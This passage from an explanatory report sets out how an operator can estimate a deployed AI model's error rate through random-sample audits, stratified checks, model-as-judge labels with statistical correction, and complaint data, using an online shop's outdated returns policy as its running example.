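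Microsoft describes fact-checking and grounding as jobs for the application that uses the toolkit. That is reasonable, since general-purpose software can't know how long a particular shop accepts returns. But it works only if the application's developer does this work, and a "Partial" rating in a summary table might lead that developer to think the toolkit already does some of it.

The page is an internal document, not an independent audit. It dates from April 2026 and covers version 1.1.0. PyPI (2026) lists version 3.3.0, released on 30 April, so newer versions may have closed some of the gaps. Connecting the confidence threshold or letting the drift detector block outputs would be fairly simple, but neither change would enable the toolkit to recognise the false 30-day answer if it came with high confidence and the usual wording.

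## Measuring accuracy in use with checked samples

Developers who have to fact-check a system's answers can't check them all, but they can estimate how often it is wrong by checking a few hundred chosen at random. This takes more staff time than a drift monitor but, unlike the monitor, it can find answers that have become false even though their wording hasn't changed.

### From a sample to an error rate

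For the online shop, an audit would work like this:

1. The system saves every answer with its question and date.
2. A program picks answers at random, giving each the same chance.
3. Someone checks each one against outside evidence, such as the returns policy in force that day. The page in the assistant's index doesn't count.
4. The shop divides the number of wrong answers by the number checked and calculates an interval.

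If a share *p* of *n* checked answers is wrong, the usual 95% interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

If the shop finds 20 errors in 400 checked answers, the estimated error rate is 5% and the interval runs from about 2.9% to 7.1%. About 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true rate. The precision depends almost entirely on how many answers the shop checks, so checking 400 gives about the same precision for a system that gives a million answers as for one that gives 10,000.

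The formula fails when the sample contains no errors, because the interval then has no width. The shop can instead use the Clopper–Pearson bound, as in the earlier threshold example. For 300 answers without an error, solving (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives a bound of about 1%. With no errors, the bound is approximately 3 ÷ *n*.

Detecting a change takes many more checks than estimating a single rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 7%, the shop would need about 2,200 checked answers in each period, which would take about 73 hours at two minutes each. With 400 in each period, the chance would be only about 22%. Large changes take far fewer checks. In the earlier example, the new returns policy raised the error rate from 5% to 15%, and about 140 checked answers in each period would give the shop an 80% chance of detecting that.

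The confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error. If the people checking miss 30% of errors, a true error rate of 5% will look like 3.5%, however large the sample. Some answers may also be impossible to judge right or wrong. If 12 of the 400 sampled answers can't be judged and another 20 are wrong, the share of wrong answers in the sample is between 5% and 8%.

### Which answers to check

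The sample has to include answers that no monitor flagged, even though flagged answers are wrong more often. In the earlier example, 15% of flagged answers were false both before and after the policy change, so a shop that checked only those would miss the 1,000 new false answers among the rest.

The shop doesn't have to sample all answers at the same rate, though. Suppose 1,000 of its 10,000 answers concern refunds, where a mistake costs $200, and a mistake in the other 9,000 costs $5. A random sample of 400 would include only about 40 refund answers. The shop could instead check 200 refund answers and 200 of the others.

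| | Answers given | Checked | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 1,000 | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Everything else | 9,000 | 200 | 8 | 4% |

Overall, 28 of the 400 checked answers are wrong, or 7%, but this is too high because refund answers make up half of the sample and only a tenth of the traffic. Weighting each rate by its share of the traffic gives

0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 4% = 4.6%.

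The interval for this overall rate is a little wider than a simple random sample would give (about ±2.5 percentage points instead of ±2.1). But the interval for refund answers shrinks from about ±9 points to ±4, and those answers matter most. They account for about 22% of the errors and 92% of the money lost.

Abbas and colleagues also object to a single accuracy figure because it counts minor and serious errors equally. They argue that some harms, such as a severe clinical error, cannot sensibly be given a price, and that an operator should instead set a maximum probability for them. An audit can test such a limit, but a low limit requires many checks. To show that a harm occurs in fewer than 0.1% of answers, an operator would need to check about 3,000 answers and find no cases.

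### Using a model as the checker

With so many answers to check, an operator may want another language model to do it. In Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, the researchers compared automatic labels with human ones. They put 300 questions from three public datasets to three small open models, and one person labelled all 900 answers according to whether they contained a factual error. A second person independently labelled 300 of the answers. The two people agreed on 90% of those, with a Cohen's κ of 0.81. (This measure corrects for agreement by chance, so that 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.)

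Most automatic labels agreed with the first person much less than that. Their κ ranged from 0.02 to 0.78, depending on the method, the instructions and the model that wrote the answers.

Much of the gap came from confusing faithfulness with factual accuracy. One set of instructions told the judge to mark any claim that the short reference answer didn't support, so a correct answer with a true extra detail counted as a hallucination. Under these instructions, GPT-5.4 marked 144 of one model's 147 correct answers as hallucinations. Its labels would give that model an error rate of 99%, while the person found 51%. When told to mark only contradictions and false details, GPT-5.4 wrongly marked 40 correct answers, and κ rose from 0.02 to 0.62.

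With the better instructions, the best judges reached 0.76 to 0.78 on the other two models' answers, which is close to the human figure. So a judge can be nearly as good as a second person, but an operator can't assume this without comparing its labels with human ones. The three best judges disagreed with the person more often on long answers, with disagreement rising from 4–5% on the shortest answers to 18–19% on the longest complete ones.

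The human figure also calls for some caution. If two careful people disagree on 10% of answers, an audit's reported error rate of 5% depends heavily on who did the checking. The shop's questions should be easier to settle than many of those in the study, since a question such as whether its returns policy allows 30 days has a definite answer.

Even a fairly good judge gives a misleading error rate if nobody corrects for its mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. If the true accuracy is *a*, the share of answers it accepts is

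0.9*a* + 0.3(1 − *a*).

The judge would score a system that is 95% accurate at 87% and one that is 50% accurate at 60%, so it understates the difference between good and bad systems.

An operator who knows the judge's two error rates can solve the equation for *a*, the true accuracy. But estimating those rates requires human labels, and the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak. If a judge accepts 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, a one-point error in the share it accepts becomes a ten-point error in the corrected accuracy. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also advises against reusing one model's correction for another without a good reason. The shop would therefore need new human labels after its provider replaced the model.

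### Combining a few human labels with many automatic ones

Prediction-powered inference is a more general way to use a judge. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it for scientists who have many machine predictions and few real measurements. Applied to an audit, the method is

estimated error rate = judge's rate on the unchecked answers − (judge's rate − human rate on the checked answers).

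The part in brackets measures how far the judge is off, and subtracting it removes the bias. Suppose the judge labels all 10,000 of the shop's answers and people check a random 400 of them.

| | Person: wrong | Person: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: wrong** | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| **Judge: right** | 4 | 364 | 368 |
| **Total** | 20 | 380 | 400 |

On these 400 answers, the judge marks 8% as wrong and humans mark 5%, so the judge's figure is 3 points too high. If the judge also marks 8% of the other 9,600 answers as wrong, the estimated error rate is 8% − 3% = 5%. If it marks 9%, the estimate rises to 6%, because the 400 probably contained a slightly smaller share of errors than the rest.

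This judge catches 80% of errors, but using it does not narrow the interval, which is about ±2.2 points, compared with ±2.1 from the human labels alone. The judge and the people disagree on 20 of the 400 answers, and there are also 20 errors, so the correction is as uncertain as the rate the shop wants to know.

*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) fixes this problem by giving the judge's labels an adjustable weight. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves the judge's labels out. The method estimates the best weight from the data, so it falls back on the human labels if the judge is useless. In the shop's case the best weight is a little under one half, and the interval narrows to about ±1.7 points. Getting an interval that narrow from human labels alone would take about 620 checked answers.

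*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for the share of human checks a judge saves. When unchecked answers far outnumber checked ones, that share is roughly the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores. The paper derives the rule for comparing two translation systems, but the same arithmetic applies to a single error rate. The squared correlation in the table is 0.37, so the shop could check about 37% fewer answers for the same precision.

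This saving is limited when the judge is no better than the system it judges. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that if the judge agrees with the true labels no more often than the system is right, no unbiased method of this kind can save more than half of the human labels. The limit applies to the shop's judge, which agrees with people on 95% of answers, because the assistant is also right 95% of the time. In tests on two benchmarks, the researchers found savings above half only when leading models of the time judged a much weaker one.

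They also warn that a judge with a high agreement rate may not be useful. If 5% of the shop's answers are wrong, a judge that marked a random 5% as wrong would report the right error rate and agree with people about 90% of the time. It would not reduce the number of human checks needed, because its marks are unrelated to which answers are wrong.

The limit doesn't apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A judge given the shop's current policy could do far better than an assistant that retrieves the old version.

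The human labels also have to come from the same period as the answers. If the shop's judge reads the old policy page too, it will still mark 8% of answers as wrong after 1 September, although the true error rate has risen to 15%. With August's human labels, prediction-powered inference would still give 5%. So would the correction that Lee and his coauthors recommend, because it works when the share of wrong answers changes only if the judge is as good at spotting them as before. A new sample of 400 human-labelled answers would contain about 60 errors, and either method would then give about 15%.

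### Test questions, complaints and reversals

A set of questions with known answers costs little to run every day, but its answer key can go out of date, as earlier sections described, and the questions can leak into training data. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how overlap between training data and test questions inflates scores by rewarding memorisation. An operator can reduce this risk by keeping the questions private and regularly replacing some of them. Even then, a score of 98% on 100 chosen questions does not estimate accuracy on the questions customers ask.

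Known-answer questions are better for deciding whether to accept an update. Chishti and colleagues propose setting a pass mark for each kind of task, such as 95% of tests for database code and 100% for correct formatting, and reviewing any update that falls short. They recommend running each question several times but don't specify how many runs are enough.

Complaints and reversals (cases in which staff overrule an answer) cost nothing extra to collect, and they concern real customers. But they arrive late. If someone buys a lamp on 1 September and relies on the 30-day answer, any complaint or reversal will come at least two weeks later.

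Complaints are also a biased sample. If the assistant wrongly tells a customer that she can't return a lamp, she may keep it, and the shop never learns of the mistake. Other customers complain about answers that were right. Suppose the assistant gives 500 false answers and 9,500 true ones, and customers complain about 10% of the false answers and 1% of the true ones. The shop would get 145 complaints, 50 about false answers and 95 about true ones, which is far below the 500 errors the assistant made. Complaints are still useful for finding particular mistakes, and a sudden increase is a good reason to check more answers on the same subject.

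### When a drift alarm goes off

A drift monitor and an audit work well together, because the monitor can run on every answer and the audit can check whether a few of them are true.

Suppose the shop checks 50 random answers every week, which takes less than two hours, and investigates if six or more are wrong. At the normal error rate of 5%, chance alone would trigger an investigation about twice a year. If the error rate rose to 15%, the check would trigger an investigation in 78% of weeks, so the shop would probably learn about the false answers on returns within a week or two, even though its drift monitor had raised no alarm. A rise from 5% to 7% would trigger an investigation in only 14% of weeks.

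The monitor helps with smaller changes that have a visible cause. If it detects that the provider has replaced the model, the shop can check several hundred extra answers that week instead of waiting for the weekly samples to add up. If accuracy has fallen, the shop can go back to the old model or send more answers to staff. If accuracy hasn't changed, it can keep the new model and use its answers as the baseline.

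An audit also protects against misreading an alarm, such as the one on 10 September, when the shop deletes the old policy page. Checking a sample of the returns answers would show that they had become correct, so nobody would restore the page. (The shop should keep such extra checks out of its regular average, or weight them, because they come from unusual weeks and subjects.)

### From the error rate to the next answer

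An audit estimates the error rate, but it can't show whether the next answer is correct. An error rate of 5% means that about 500 of the shop's 10,000 answers are false, and the shop knows only about the ones in the sample.

The error rate does help users decide which answers to check, since they rarely know the chance of error otherwise. By the earlier rule, a check that catches 80% of errors in the example is worth up to 0.10 × 0.8 × $200 = $16 for a refund answer and about 16 cents for any other. These figures hold only while the shop's policies, its customers' questions and the assistant stay much as they were when staff checked the sample. If the shop changes its refund rules after the audit, an assistant that passed could still give customers false answers about refunds.
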